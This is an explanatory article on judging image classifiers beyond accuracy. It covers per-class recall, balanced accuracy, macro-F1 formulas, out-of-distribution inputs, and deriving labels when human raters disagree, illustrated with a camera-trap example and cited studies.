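# Judging image classifiers by class and on unfamiliar inputs instead of by accuracy alone

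## What an accuracy figure averages over

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "deer" or "fox", from a fixed list. Each label on the list is a class. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from training data, a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled. An evaluator tests a classifier by running it on a test set, a separate collection of labelled pictures not used in training, and comparing its labels with the ones people gave. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test pictures on which the two labels match.

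Accuracy is easy to compute, and researchers report it often. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify how 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences evaluated two-class classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, the general conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50%.

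Accuracy is an average over every picture in the test set. A classifier can have very high accuracy and still fail on almost every picture of a rare class, or on pictures from places the training data didn't cover.

### One table, three classes

In an invented example, a motion-triggered camera in a wood has taken 1,000 pictures. Of these, 800 show only moving leaves, 150 show deer and 50 show a fox. A classifier labels each picture, and someone who has looked at them all counts how many pictures of each class received each label.

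| True class | Predicted empty | Predicted deer | Predicted fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 784 | 12 | 4 | 800 |
| Deer | 27 | 120 | 3 | 150 |
| Fox | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the pictures of one true class, each column holds the pictures that received one label, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal. (Some authors turn it round. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the predictions in the rows, so it pays to check before reading one.)

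The row total is the class's support. Dividing it by the size of the test set gives the class's prevalence, here 80% for empty frames, 15% for deer and 5% for foxes. Recall, also called per-class accuracy, is the share of a class's pictures that receive the right label. It is calculated from a single row, and here it is 98% for empty frames (784 of 800), 80% for deer (120 of 150) and 20% for foxes (10 of 50). Precision is calculated from a column, and is the share of the pictures with a given label that belong to that class. The classifier labeled 17 pictures "fox" and 10 of those were foxes, so the precision for foxes is 59%.

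A ranger who opened the folder marked "fox" would find mostly foxes and might be satisfied with the results. But the other 40 fox pictures are in other folders, including 30 among the empty frames, which nobody will look through.

The accuracy of this classifier is (784 + 120 + 10) / 1,000, or 91.4%. The plain average of its three recalls, called balanced accuracy, is 66%. Both figures correctly summarize the same table and differ only in how they weight its rows.

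### Why the common classes dominate

Call the size of the test set N, the number of pictures in class k n<sub>k</sub>, and the number of those that received the right label c<sub>k</sub>. Accuracy is the sum of all the c<sub>k</sub> divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by n<sub>k</sub> leaves its value alone but splits it into two familiar factors:

accuracy = Σ c<sub>k</sub> / N = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> / N) × (c<sub>k</sub> / n<sub>k</sub>) = Σ prevalence<sub>k</sub> × recall<sub>k</sub>

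Accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by prevalence. For the camera, that is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.784 + 0.120 + 0.010 = 0.914. Recall on empty frames counts sixteen times as much as recall on foxes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the two-class version of this identity.

Suppose the developers improve the classifier so that it recognises 20 foxes instead of 10. This doubles its recall on foxes but raises accuracy by one percentage point. Correcting ten of the sixteen empty frames it now labels as animals would raise accuracy by the same amount. If the classifier instead stopped recognising foxes altogether, accuracy would fall from 91.4% to 90.4%.

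The identity also puts a limit on how bad things can be. The errors on one class cannot outnumber all the errors together, so prevalence × (1 − recall) is at most 1 − accuracy, and therefore

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − accuracy) / prevalence

At 91.4% accuracy, recall must be at least 89% on empty frames and at least 43% on deer. For foxes the bound is below zero, so a classifier that missed all fifty could still reach 91.4%. The same is true of any class whose prevalence is below the overall error rate.

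Baygin and colleagues work through an extreme example. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are positive, meaning that they have the condition being tested for. A rule that labels every case negative has an accuracy of 99.0%. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of 94.9%, so ranking by accuracy puts the useless rule first. They constructed this example to isolate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often published accuracy figures are this misleading.

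Real camera data show the conflict between common and rare classes in a milder form. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort pictures from Kenya into 17 kinds of animal and tested them against an expert's labels. Some of the training sets held 700 pictures of each kind. Others kept every available picture, and one of these had 44,622 pictures of impala and about a fiftieth as many of warthogs. With the larger, lopsided sets, recall rose for impala, plains zebra and four other common classes, and fell for six classes including camel and warthog. These changes were generally 5 to 10 percentage points. The same networks did slightly better on pictures of low to middling difficulty, which made up most of the test set. Hockerts and colleagues conclude that the best training set depends on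 whether the common species or the rare ones matter more to the user. They could see this trade-off because they reported recall for every species as well as overall accuracy.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Many people would call the fox classifier biased. The word has at least three meanings here, and each calls for different evidence.

Class-wise bias means that error rates, or kinds of error, differ systematically between classes. Both differ in the camera example. The classifier misses foxes far more often than deer, and it mostly labels the missed foxes "empty" rather than "deer". An evaluator can see all of this in the confusion matrix, though with only 50 foxes, some of it might be due to chance.

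Group bias means systematically different errors between groups defined by something other than the class, such as gender, country or hospital. A confusion matrix for the whole test set does not show it, so the evaluator has to know which group each picture belongs to and make a separate matrix for each group. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) cites a case from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45% of which come from the United States. Shankar and colleagues found in 2017 that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several classes, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India. Recall on "bridegroom" over the whole test set could still be high if most of the bridegroom pictures came from the United States.

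The remaining meaning concerns the evaluator, not the classifier. Suresh and Guttag use "evaluation bias" for testing on data that do not represent the people or things the system will be used on, and they add that a badly chosen measure can make the problem worse. Reporting only a flattering average is one such error. Their example is commercial face-analysis software, which performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women in a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. These women's faces made up 7.4% of one common benchmark (a shared test set) and 4.4% of another. As with the foxes, a small group has little effect on the average, so a system that got every one of those faces wrong would lose at most 4.4 points of accuracy on the second benchmark. To fix this error, the evaluator has to change the test set or break the results down by group, because retraining the software does not address it.

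Opitz uses "bias" in yet another, neutral sense, to mean the number of times a classifier predicts a given class. In this sense, the classifier's bias towards foxes is 17.

### Pictures unlike the training data

So far, the test pictures have come from the same camera and the same three classes as the training data. That may no longer be true once a classifier is in use. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the training data, and the term covers two distinct situations.

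Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate two kinds of unfamiliar input with a self-driving vehicle whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A picture of a car at night is a shifted image, because it shows a class the model knows in a setting unlike the training data. A bicycle belongs to none of the model's classes, so a picture of one is an unknown-class image. The technical literature calls the first case covariate shift and the second semantic shift. Wang and colleagues distinguish them by asking which attributes of a picture determine its category and which can vary without changing it. In medicine, according to *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the attributes that can vary include the imaging view, the image quality and the acquisition protocol, which often differ between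 medical centres.

Shifted images and unknown-class images call for different tests. A shifted image still has a right answer on the list, so the evaluator can collect pictures from the new setting and compute recall as before. When the image shows an unknown class, such as a badger walking past the camera in the wood, "empty", "deer" and "fox" are all wrong, and the confusion matrix has no row for the mistake. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction on such inputs, so the evaluator has to measure separately how well the model flags pictures as unfamiliar. An accuracy of 91.4% on a test set without badgers does not measure that ability.

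### Subjective and specialised tasks

A single average is riskier for some tasks than for others. Subjective tasks, such as judging what emotion a face expresses or whether a street is pleasant, are one riskier group, because competent people can label the same clear picture differently without any of them being wrong. A task can be difficult without being subjective. The volunteers who labelled the Kenyan pictures disagreed about some of them, but each animal belonged to one species, and Hockerts and colleagues could rely on an expert to identify it. No expert can settle whether a street is pleasant in that way.

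On a subjective task, each test label stands for a range of opinions, so an answer scored as wrong may be one that many people share. There is no reason to expect such cases to be spread evenly across classes or questions. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares the answers of models that process images and text with those of human annotators on questions about urban scenes. Most models scored higher on questions closely tied to visible attributes than on appraisals such as the overall impression. A single average over both kinds of question would overstate how well these models match people's appraisals and understate how well they report what is visible.

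Domain-specific tasks come from a specialised field, such as dermatology or wildlife monitoring. Labelling the pictures usually takes expertise, the classes appear in whatever proportions occur in practice, and new kinds of picture keep arriving. The rare classes are often the reason for doing the work. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this point about rare species in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. Their results also vary widely between sites, which an average can conceal. They tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera sites without training it on pictures from those sites. It scored above 90% at 161 sites and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

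Those scores are averages of per-class recall, so the spread does not come from common species outweighing rare ones. Jeon and colleagues also made the test easier by giving the model a list of the species to expect at each site and by setting aside, for separate analysis, any species with fewer than ten pictures in a given stretch of time. A reserve manager who knew only the average over all 546 sites could say little about how well the model would do at any one of them.

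### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is the right measure for some jobs. Suppose a volunteer checks every label from the camera in the wood and corrects each mistake with one click. Then 8.6% of the pictures need a click, it doesn't matter which ones, and accuracy directly measures the volunteer's workload. This works if every error matters equally and the classes appear in use in the same proportions as in the test set.

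The condition on costs can be written out. Give each kind of mistake a cost. The average cost per picture is then

Σ prevalence<sub>k</sub> × Σ (share of class k that receives label j) × (cost of calling k "j")

where the inner sum runs over the labels j. If every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer costs nothing, the whole expression shrinks to 1 − accuracy. With any other costs it generally does not. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) lays out the values that accuracy implies for a syphilis test: treating a healthy patient scores zero, and so does leaving an infected one untreated. Flores and colleagues object on the same grounds to accuracy in prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may lead to death and a false alarm to unnecessary treatment with lasting side effects.

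The condition on prevalence fails as soon as someone moves the camera. Near a den, where half the pictures show foxes, 30% show deer and 20% are empty, the same three recalls give an accuracy of 53.6%. At a quiet spot with 95% empty frames, 4% deer and 1% foxes, they give 96.5%. The classifier is no worse in the one place and no better in the other. (Even this calculation assumes that the recalls survive the move, and a new background may well change them.)

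Flores and colleagues add the condition that the people concerned agree on the trade-offs, and they judge that real applications rarely meet all of these conditions. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a large group of image-analysis experts, advises evaluators to start with the "domain interest", which is what the users of the images need to find out, and to choose a measure that fits it. That measure is accuracy for the volunteer with the mouse, and the bottom row of the table for an ecologist who wants to know how often foxes visit the wood.

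## Deciding what counts as correct when people disagree

Before an evaluator can fill in a confusion matrix, someone has to decide the true class of every picture. One careful look is enough for a fox in front of a camera, but when six people call a face sad and four call it afraid, the evaluator needs a rule for turning those ten opinions into a standard for judging the classifier. Changing the rule moves pictures from one row of the matrix to another, which changes the recalls even if the classifier's answers stay the same.

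### From votes to a label

A majority vote gives a picture the label that more than half the raters chose, so some pictures end up without a label. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists each classified 73 tissue samples as either a skin cancer or a common wart. All six agreed on 43 samples. They split three against three on five samples, and on four others most of them chose "wart" where the original label was "cancer". A vote among these six would therefore have changed or removed the label of nine samples, about one in eight. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, the dermatologist with the longest experience gave an extra opinion to break ties. The analysis also left out answers that expressed uncertainty, but excluding doubtful cases makes the test easier than clinical practice.

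With a long list of labels there may be no majority, so the evaluator can use the label with the most votes instead. When raters choose among eight emotions, a label can win with 30% of the votes, and the picture then counts as much as one on which everybody agreed.

Doctors often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which complicates the vote. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, show a skin photograph that six dermatologists assessed. Earlier work on the same data gave a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and used the condition with the highest total as the label. Four of the six dermatologists listed haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Haemangioma ranked higher, though, and wins by 3.5 points to 3.3 if conditions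 that share a place each get full points. The label "haemangioma" alone doesn't show that five of the six considered melanoma.

If people rate pictures on a scale, the evaluator can average the scores and apply a cut-off. The resulting label doesn't show how far the average was from the cut-off or how much the raters disagreed. A photo that everyone scores 5 has the same average as one that half the raters score 2 and the other half score 8. Strict raters can also lower the averages of the pictures they happened to see. In *ENHANCE (ENriching Health data by ANnotations of Crowd and Experts)* (2021), students and crowd workers scored the shape, border and colour of skin lesions, and the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to the same mean and spread before averaging. This corrects for strictness, but it also removes a real difference if one rater saw mostly abnormal lesions.

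The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of votes, which loses only the record of who cast which vote. But estimating that distribution reliably takes many raters, and the evaluator no longer has one right answer per image.

### Good and bad photographs

The Aesthetic Visual Analysis dataset (AVA) is a well-studied case of the cut-off rule. It contains about 250,000 photos from a photography website, each with between 78 and 549 scores from 1 to 10. *Image Aesthetic Assessment* (Deng, Loy and Tang, 2016) describes the standard test, which labels a photo "good" if its mean score is above 5 and "bad" if it is below 5. This makes about 14,000 of the 20,000 test photos good and 6,000 bad.

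A program that labels every photo good has an accuracy of 14,000 / 20,000, or 70%. Its recall is 100% on good photos and zero on bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The published methods that Deng and colleagues list for this test had accuracies between 68% and 78%, so at least one was less accurate than this program.

They also trained one network in two ways, once with random batches of photos, which were mostly good, and once with batches that were half good and half bad. The recalls below follow from the published accuracy and balanced accuracy, since accuracy weights the two recalls 70:30 here and balanced accuracy weights them equally.

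| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recall, good | Recall, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every photo "good" | 70% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| RAPID, an earlier method | 75.4% | 61.8% | 96% | 28% |
| Network, random batches | 77.7% | 70.4% | 89% | 52% |
| Network, half-and-half batches | 74.1% | 72.8% | 76% | 70% |

Random batches give higher accuracy, but half-and-half batches give higher balanced accuracy. RAPID is more accurate than the half-and-half network but misses nearly three quarters of the bad photos.

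The results also move with the cut-off. An easier version of the test keeps only the tenth of photos with the highest mean scores and the tenth with the lowest. One 2016 network scored 76.9% on the standard test and 84.9% on this one. The real difference is larger than it looks, because good and bad photos are equally common in the easier version and a constant answer gets only 50%. (The two versions use different training photos as well, so the test labels may not account for all of it.)

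*Effective Aesthetics Prediction with Multi-level Spatially Pooled Features* (Hosu, Goldlücke and Saupe, 2019) calls the cut-off of 5 arbitrary. The average AVA photo scores 5.5, so a photo with a mean of 5.1 counts as good even though it is worse than average. Near the cut-off, a photo's label depends on who happened to vote. AVA photos have about 210 votes each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of, say, 1.5, the standard error of the mean is 1.5 / √210, or about 0.10, and another 210 voters could easily move a photo with a mean of 5.05 below the cut-off. AADB, a smaller collection of photos, averages the scores of only five raters, according to *A Survey on Image Aesthetic Assessment* (Anwar, Kanwal and colleagues, 2021). With the same spread of opinion, its standard error would be larger, at 0.67.

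Hosu and colleagues prefer Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, the evaluator ranks the photos once by the program's predicted score and once by the raters' mean score, and correlates the two sets of ranks. A result of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. Hosu and colleagues argue that people want these programs for jobs such as sorting a photo collection, where the order matters over the whole scale. Two systems with almost the same accuracy, 81.5% and 81.7%, had rank correlations of 0.612 and 0.756. When the researchers retrained the system with the lower correlation on a different base network, its accuracy fell to 72.3% but its correlation rose to 0.639.

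They had designed the stronger system themselves to do well on correlation, but their objection to the cut-off still holds. Rank correlation also misses some errors. It stays the same if a program scores every photo two points too high, and like accuracy it is one average over all the photos. Ghosal and Smolic (2022), in *Image Aesthetics Assessment Using Graph Attention Network*, report that most recent methods predict the mean score directly. They criticize binary accuracy because the classes are unequal, the cut-off is arbitrary and the ranking is lost.

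### How far people agree on each class

Raters usually disagree more about some classes than others. Suppose the winning label gets an average of 90% of the votes on faces labelled "joy" but only 55% on faces labelled "anger". Scored against the winning labels, the raters themselves have an average recall of 90% on joy and 55% on anger. A classifier with recalls of 85% and 50% is five points worse than the raters on each class and has the same 35-point gap between classes. Reporting that gap as the classifier's bias against anger would attribute to the classifier a difference that comes from the labels.

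A classifier can exceed these figures, because one that always gives the most popular answer can beat the average rater. But small panels of raters also limit measured accuracy. If 55% of all people would call a face angry and 45% would call it afraid, the majority of five randomly chosen raters will say "afraid" 41% of the time, and the majority of 25 will do so 31% of the time. A classifier that always gave the more popular answer would therefore match the five-rater label on only 59% of such faces, compared with 99% if the split were 90:10.

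*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a probability model. Even an expert almost always needs near-certain labels to score highly, and where the labels vary a lot, an expert and a random labeller may score about the same. This variation also makes good and poor models harder to tell apart by their scores.

Evaluators can put a classifier's score in context by scoring people on the same test. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), people who placed faces on a ten-step scale of skin tone agreed on the exact step only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. A classifier with 40% exact matches would therefore be doing about as well as a second person, though its score would look very poor without that comparison. One expert labelled the full set of 3,564 people, which keeps the labels consistent but means that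 a classifier's score measures agreement with one person's judgment.

A fair comparison must not let raters help set the answers they are scored against. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a leave-one-out design, which scores one dermatologist and the models against a reference supplied by the other dermatologists. This design requires each dermatologist's separate answers, which the researchers could recover for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case than the rest, and their dermatologists were less confident.

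*Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a human comparison on 300 pictures, each with a statement about the emotions it evokes. Twenty-five people judged whether the statements fitted and averaged 91.6%, against 79.0% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. People tended to score higher on the kinds of statement that the benchmark's five annotators had agreed on more. They scored highest, at 95.3%, on statements that put the picture in a wider scene, where the annotators had agreed most, and lowest, at 89.6%, on statements about how a particular kind of viewer would react. Wu and colleagues had already removed the 2.5% of items on which the annotators split three to two. Keeping them would probably have lowered the human average by about a point, far too little to close the gap with GPT-4o.

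Splitting the results by how much the raters agreed helps show whether errors come from images that are hard to label or from a weak model. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) calls a case easy if all three dermatologists gave the same diagnosis, medium if two did and hard if none agreed. If an emotion classifier's recall is still much lower on anger than on joy among pictures with unanimous labels, disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain the gap.

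### Scoring against the votes

An evaluator who has the full distribution of raters' labels can give partial credit. If six people call a face sad and four call it afraid, the answer "sad" scores 0.6, "afraid" scores 0.4 and any other answer scores 0. The best possible score on this face is therefore 0.6. The average score over all pictures is the chance that the classifier agrees with a randomly chosen rater. The evaluator can report the best possible score for each class next to the classifier's actual score.

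Most classifiers give a probability for every label, and these can be set against the votes directly. One measure is the Hellinger distance. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of votes for label k and q<sub>k</sub> is the classifier's probability for it, the distance is

h = √(1 − Σ √(p<sub>k</sub> × q<sub>k</sub>))

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Three invented classifiers show what it adds:

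| Classifier | Sad | Afraid | Joyful | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.32 |
| C | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.63 |

All three classifiers would output "sad", so a majority label marks them all correct. But B is far more confident than the raters were, and C's second choice is a label that no rater chose.

Ten votes are too few to estimate a distribution precisely, since a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VisAlign*, collected 134 votes for each blurred, cropped or otherwise degraded animal picture, which cuts the error to about 4 points. They too measure Hellinger distance, though their printed formula differs from the standard one above and can exceed 1. They argue that the distance reflects how a classifier spreads its probability over wrong labels, but when all the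 raters agree, the standard formula depends only on the probability of the agreed label.

Many datasets don't include individual annotators' labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates the readings of nine dermatologists for each picture in a collection of about 25,000 skin lesions, because no public record of individual readings exists. The simulation applies the same confusion rates to every picture of a condition, so it can represent how often doctors confuse one condition with another, but not which particular pictures they would disagree about.

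Even with real votes, having too few raters is a separate problem from lasting disagreement among them. If six raters say "sad" and four say "afraid", and we start with no view about the split, the probability that most people would say "sad" is only about 73%. With 600 votes to 400, it would be practically certain that most people would say "sad", but about two in five would still say "afraid".

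Stutz and colleagues mainly address the shortage of raters. For each skin case, they generate 1,000 distributions that are plausible given the dermatologists' lists, score a classifier against the leading diagnosis in each, and average the results. In the haemangioma case, two classifiers each offered three diagnoses. Both included haemangioma, so both would be correct by the single label. The one that also included melanoma scored 100% against the plausible distributions. The other scored 70%, or 52% under a different statistical model of the same lists.

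The full dataset covers 419 conditions, and the leading diagnosis was in real doubt in at least a quarter of the cases. Accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable distributions, and single labels usually gave higher scores. Stutz and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which requires the classifier's top two or three diagnoses to match the dermatologists'. On this measure, scores fell sharply and the four classifiers ranked differently. One weakness of the method is that its results depend heavily on how far someone decides to trust the dermatologists.

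### Labels that overlap in meaning

Sometimes the problem is the list of labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) describe some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as practically indistinguishable, such as "monitor" and "screen" or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Other labels differ in meaning but fit the same picture. For example, a desktop computer usually comes with a monitor and a keyboard.

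Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked five raters per picture which of several candidate labels applied, and counted a classifier's answer as correct if it matched any accepted label. They also calculated how often a classifier that chose at random among the accepted labels would match the official one. For "desktop computer" the figure was about 30%, and no classifier could do better if the official labels were an unbiased pick from the valid ones. Two strong networks reached 71% because they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling process tends to favour. Their recall on this class therefore partly measures how well they predict which correct label ImageNet uses.

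Kirichenko and colleagues used the new multiple labels to check an apparent class-wise bias. Training on heavily cropped pictures raises a network's average accuracy but lowers recall on some classes. Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points, but only 37 did under the multiple labels. The average loss on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For example, heavy cropping made the network predict "sunglasses" more often for pictures from both sunglasses classes, so recall fell on one and rose on the other, though a user would not notice any mistake.

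Other losses were real errors. Among the confusions on the worst-affected classes, about 53% involved similar but distinct things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% involved unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. The rest involved near-identical labels (16%) or objects that often appear together (21%).

To tell overlapping classes from distinct ones that a model confuses, an evaluator can calculate how many of the pictures with one label also carry the other. The share is 87% for the two sunglasses classes and 9% for frying pan and wok. Merging the sunglasses classes therefore loses little, but merging pans and woks would hide a failure. The multiple labels are themselves biased, because Beyer and colleagues drew the candidates from the original labels and the predictions of existing networks. They could not include a correct label that none of these sources had suggested.

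### Is disagreement only noise?

Some disagreement may come from careless or unskilled raters, and better raters do sometimes agree more. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, agreement on the main diagnosis rose from 0.46 among residents to 0.64 among board-certified dermatologists and 0.80 among nail specialists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the trend is what one would expect if skill mattered, in which case more training or better raters would improve the labels.

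If disagreement came only from random slips, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Lee and colleagues tested this by showing workers some of the degraded animal pictures twice. Agreement was 0.91 between a worker's own two answers and 0.80 between workers, where 1 is perfect. Some workers may have remembered their earlier answers, which would inflate the 0.91. Still, the difference suggests that part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, even on a task as unemotional as recognising animals.

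The wording and layout of the question can also shift answers. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that the order of the steps on a skin-tone scale can affect how uncertain raters are. It also compared raters' judgements with their own skin tone, a check that requires the dataset to include information about the raters.

The choice of rule for combining raters' answers depends partly on whether their disagreement is noise. Beyer and colleagues estimated each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement and adjusted for them when combining answers, which worked better than a simple majority vote. This makes sense when there is a fact to get right, such as whether a picture contains a keyboard. On a question of taste or feeling, the same method would treat people who consistently see things differently as unreliable and reduce their influence. If those people mostly belong to one group, the labels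 will be biased against that group's views before any classifier learns from them. An evaluator can look for this bias if each vote is stored with an anonymous code for the rater, as in AADB, but not if only the winning labels are kept.

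## Computing a score for each class and averaging the scores

Once every test picture has a label, the evaluator can fill in the confusion matrix and score each class separately. A reader can take in three scores at a glance, but not 17 or 419, and someone choosing between classifiers usually wants a single number. So evaluators average the class scores. Any average gives each class a weight, and the weights can change which classifier ranks highest.

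### Recall, precision and F1

As before, class k has n<sub>k</sub> test pictures, and c<sub>k</sub> of them received the right label. If the classifier gave that label to m<sub>k</sub> pictures in all, then

recall<sub>k</sub> = c<sub>k</sub> / n<sub>k</sub>

precision<sub>k</sub> = c<sub>k</sub> / m<sub>k</sub>

F1<sub>k</sub> = 2 × precision<sub>k</sub> × recall<sub>k</sub> / (precision<sub>k</sub> + recall<sub>k</sub>) = 2c<sub>k</sub> / (n<sub>k</sub> + m<sub>k</sub>)

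For the camera in the wood, these come to:

| Class | Pictures (n) | Labels given (m) | Correct (c) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 800 | 841 | 784 | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| Deer | 150 | 142 | 120 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.822 |
| Fox | 50 | 17 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.588 | 0.299 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two than a plain average is. For foxes the plain average would be 0.39. A classifier can't get a high F1 through high precision or high recall alone. One that labels every picture "fox" has perfect recall on foxes but an F1 of 0.10, and one that applies the label to only one picture, an obvious fox, has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.04.

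Two classifiers can still have the same F1 but differ in a way that matters to the user. Suppose another classifier finds 20 of the 50 foxes and also puts 64 other pictures in the fox folder. Its F1 is 40 / 134, or 0.299, exactly the same as the first classifier's. An ecologist who checks the folder by hand anyway would much prefer this classifier, because it finds twice as many foxes.

Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how common the other classes are. If the classifier confused classes at the same rates near the den, where half the pictures show foxes, the precision of "fox" would rise from 59% to 93% and that of "empty" would fall from 93% to 36%. Opitz points out that an evaluator can estimate a classifier's precision in a new place from its recalls on one test set, an estimate of the class mix in the new place and a count of the labels the classifier gives there. Old precision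 figures can't be used in the same way to estimate new recalls.

### Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and weighted F1

With K classes and N test pictures, the three usual averages are

balanced accuracy = (1 / K) × Σ recall<sub>k</sub>

macro-F1 = (1 / K) × Σ F1<sub>k</sub>

weighted F1 = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> / N) × F1<sub>k</sub>

The table below gives the scores for the camera's classifier, for a version that sends the ten foxes the original recognises to the "empty" folder, and for a program that always answers "empty".

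| Measure | Classifier | No foxes recognised | Always "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.800 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.711 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.692 | 0.591 | 0.296 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.660 | 0.593 | 0.333 |

Misclassifying every fox lowers weighted F1 by two points but macro-F1 by ten. Weighted F1 favours common classes much as accuracy does. If the weight on each F1<sub>k</sub> were (n<sub>k</sub> + m<sub>k</sub>) / 2N, the denominators would cancel and the sum would be Σ c<sub>k</sub> / N, which is accuracy. Weighted F1 uses n<sub>k</sub> / N instead, which is nearly the same when the classifier assigns each label about as often as the class occurs.

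Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and notes that weighted F1 can move the wrong way. Suppose a test set has 1,000 empty frames and ten foxes, and a classifier labels 100 of the empty frames "fox" but recognises all ten foxes. Adding an eleventh fox that it also recognises lowers weighted F1 from 0.9396 to 0.9390, because the new picture gives more weight to the fox class, which has the lower F1.

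Balanced accuracy is the chance that the classifier correctly labels a picture drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. A program that ignores the pictures and guesses has an expected score of 1 / K, so the camera's 0.66 is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Balanced accuracy also stays the same when the class mix changes, as long as the recall for each class does not change. Near the den it would still be 0.66, while macro-F1 would fall from 0.69 to 0.53.

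The weakness of balanced accuracy is that it drops only slightly when images from a large class are wrongly given another class's label. If the classifier moved another 5% of the empty frames into the fox folder, balanced accuracy would drop by 1.7 points. But those 40 extra pictures without a fox would reduce the precision of "fox" from 59% to 18%, and macro-F1 would drop by 4.6 points. Macro-F1 suits a user who relies on the labels, though precision for each class is more informative.

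Like any average, balanced accuracy can also hide a weak class. Opitz looks back at a 2017 contest in sorting tweets into three classes of sentiment, which the organisers judged by balanced accuracy. One of the two joint winners scored 68.1%, with recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9%, with recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%. The geometric mean of the recalls, which is more sensitive to a single low value, puts the fifth-placed system slightly ahead, at 66.8% to 66.5%.

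### Two formulas for macro-F1

Papers use "macro-F1" for two different formulas. The one above averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the camera, average precision is 0.789 and average recall is 0.660, so the second formula gives 0.72 instead of 0.69.

The gap can be much larger. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) prove that the second formula never gives a lower result than the first and can exceed it by up to 0.5. In one of their examples, class A has 100 pictures, all labelled correctly, and class B has 10,100, of which 10,000 are wrongly labelled "A". The classifier is right less than 2% of the time. Class A has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and class B has the reverse, so each class has an F1 of about 0.02, as does their average. But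 average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, so the second formula gives 0.50.

Opitz shows that every kind of guessing has the same expected score, 1 / K, under the second formula, which makes a convenient baseline. Under the first formula, the score for guessing depends on how well the guesses match the class mix. But the second formula lets high precision on one class make up for low precision on another before recall enters the calculation, which defeats the purpose of scoring the classes separately. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula. They also found that the choice of formula can reverse the order of two classifiers.

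Opitz cites a team in a 2023 contest that, because of this ambiguity, developed its system with one formula and learned only later that the organisers were using the other. Of 42 papers in which organisers described such contests, only about 24% gave a formula for their measure, and about 74% either did not justify choosing it or did so only with a stock phrase.

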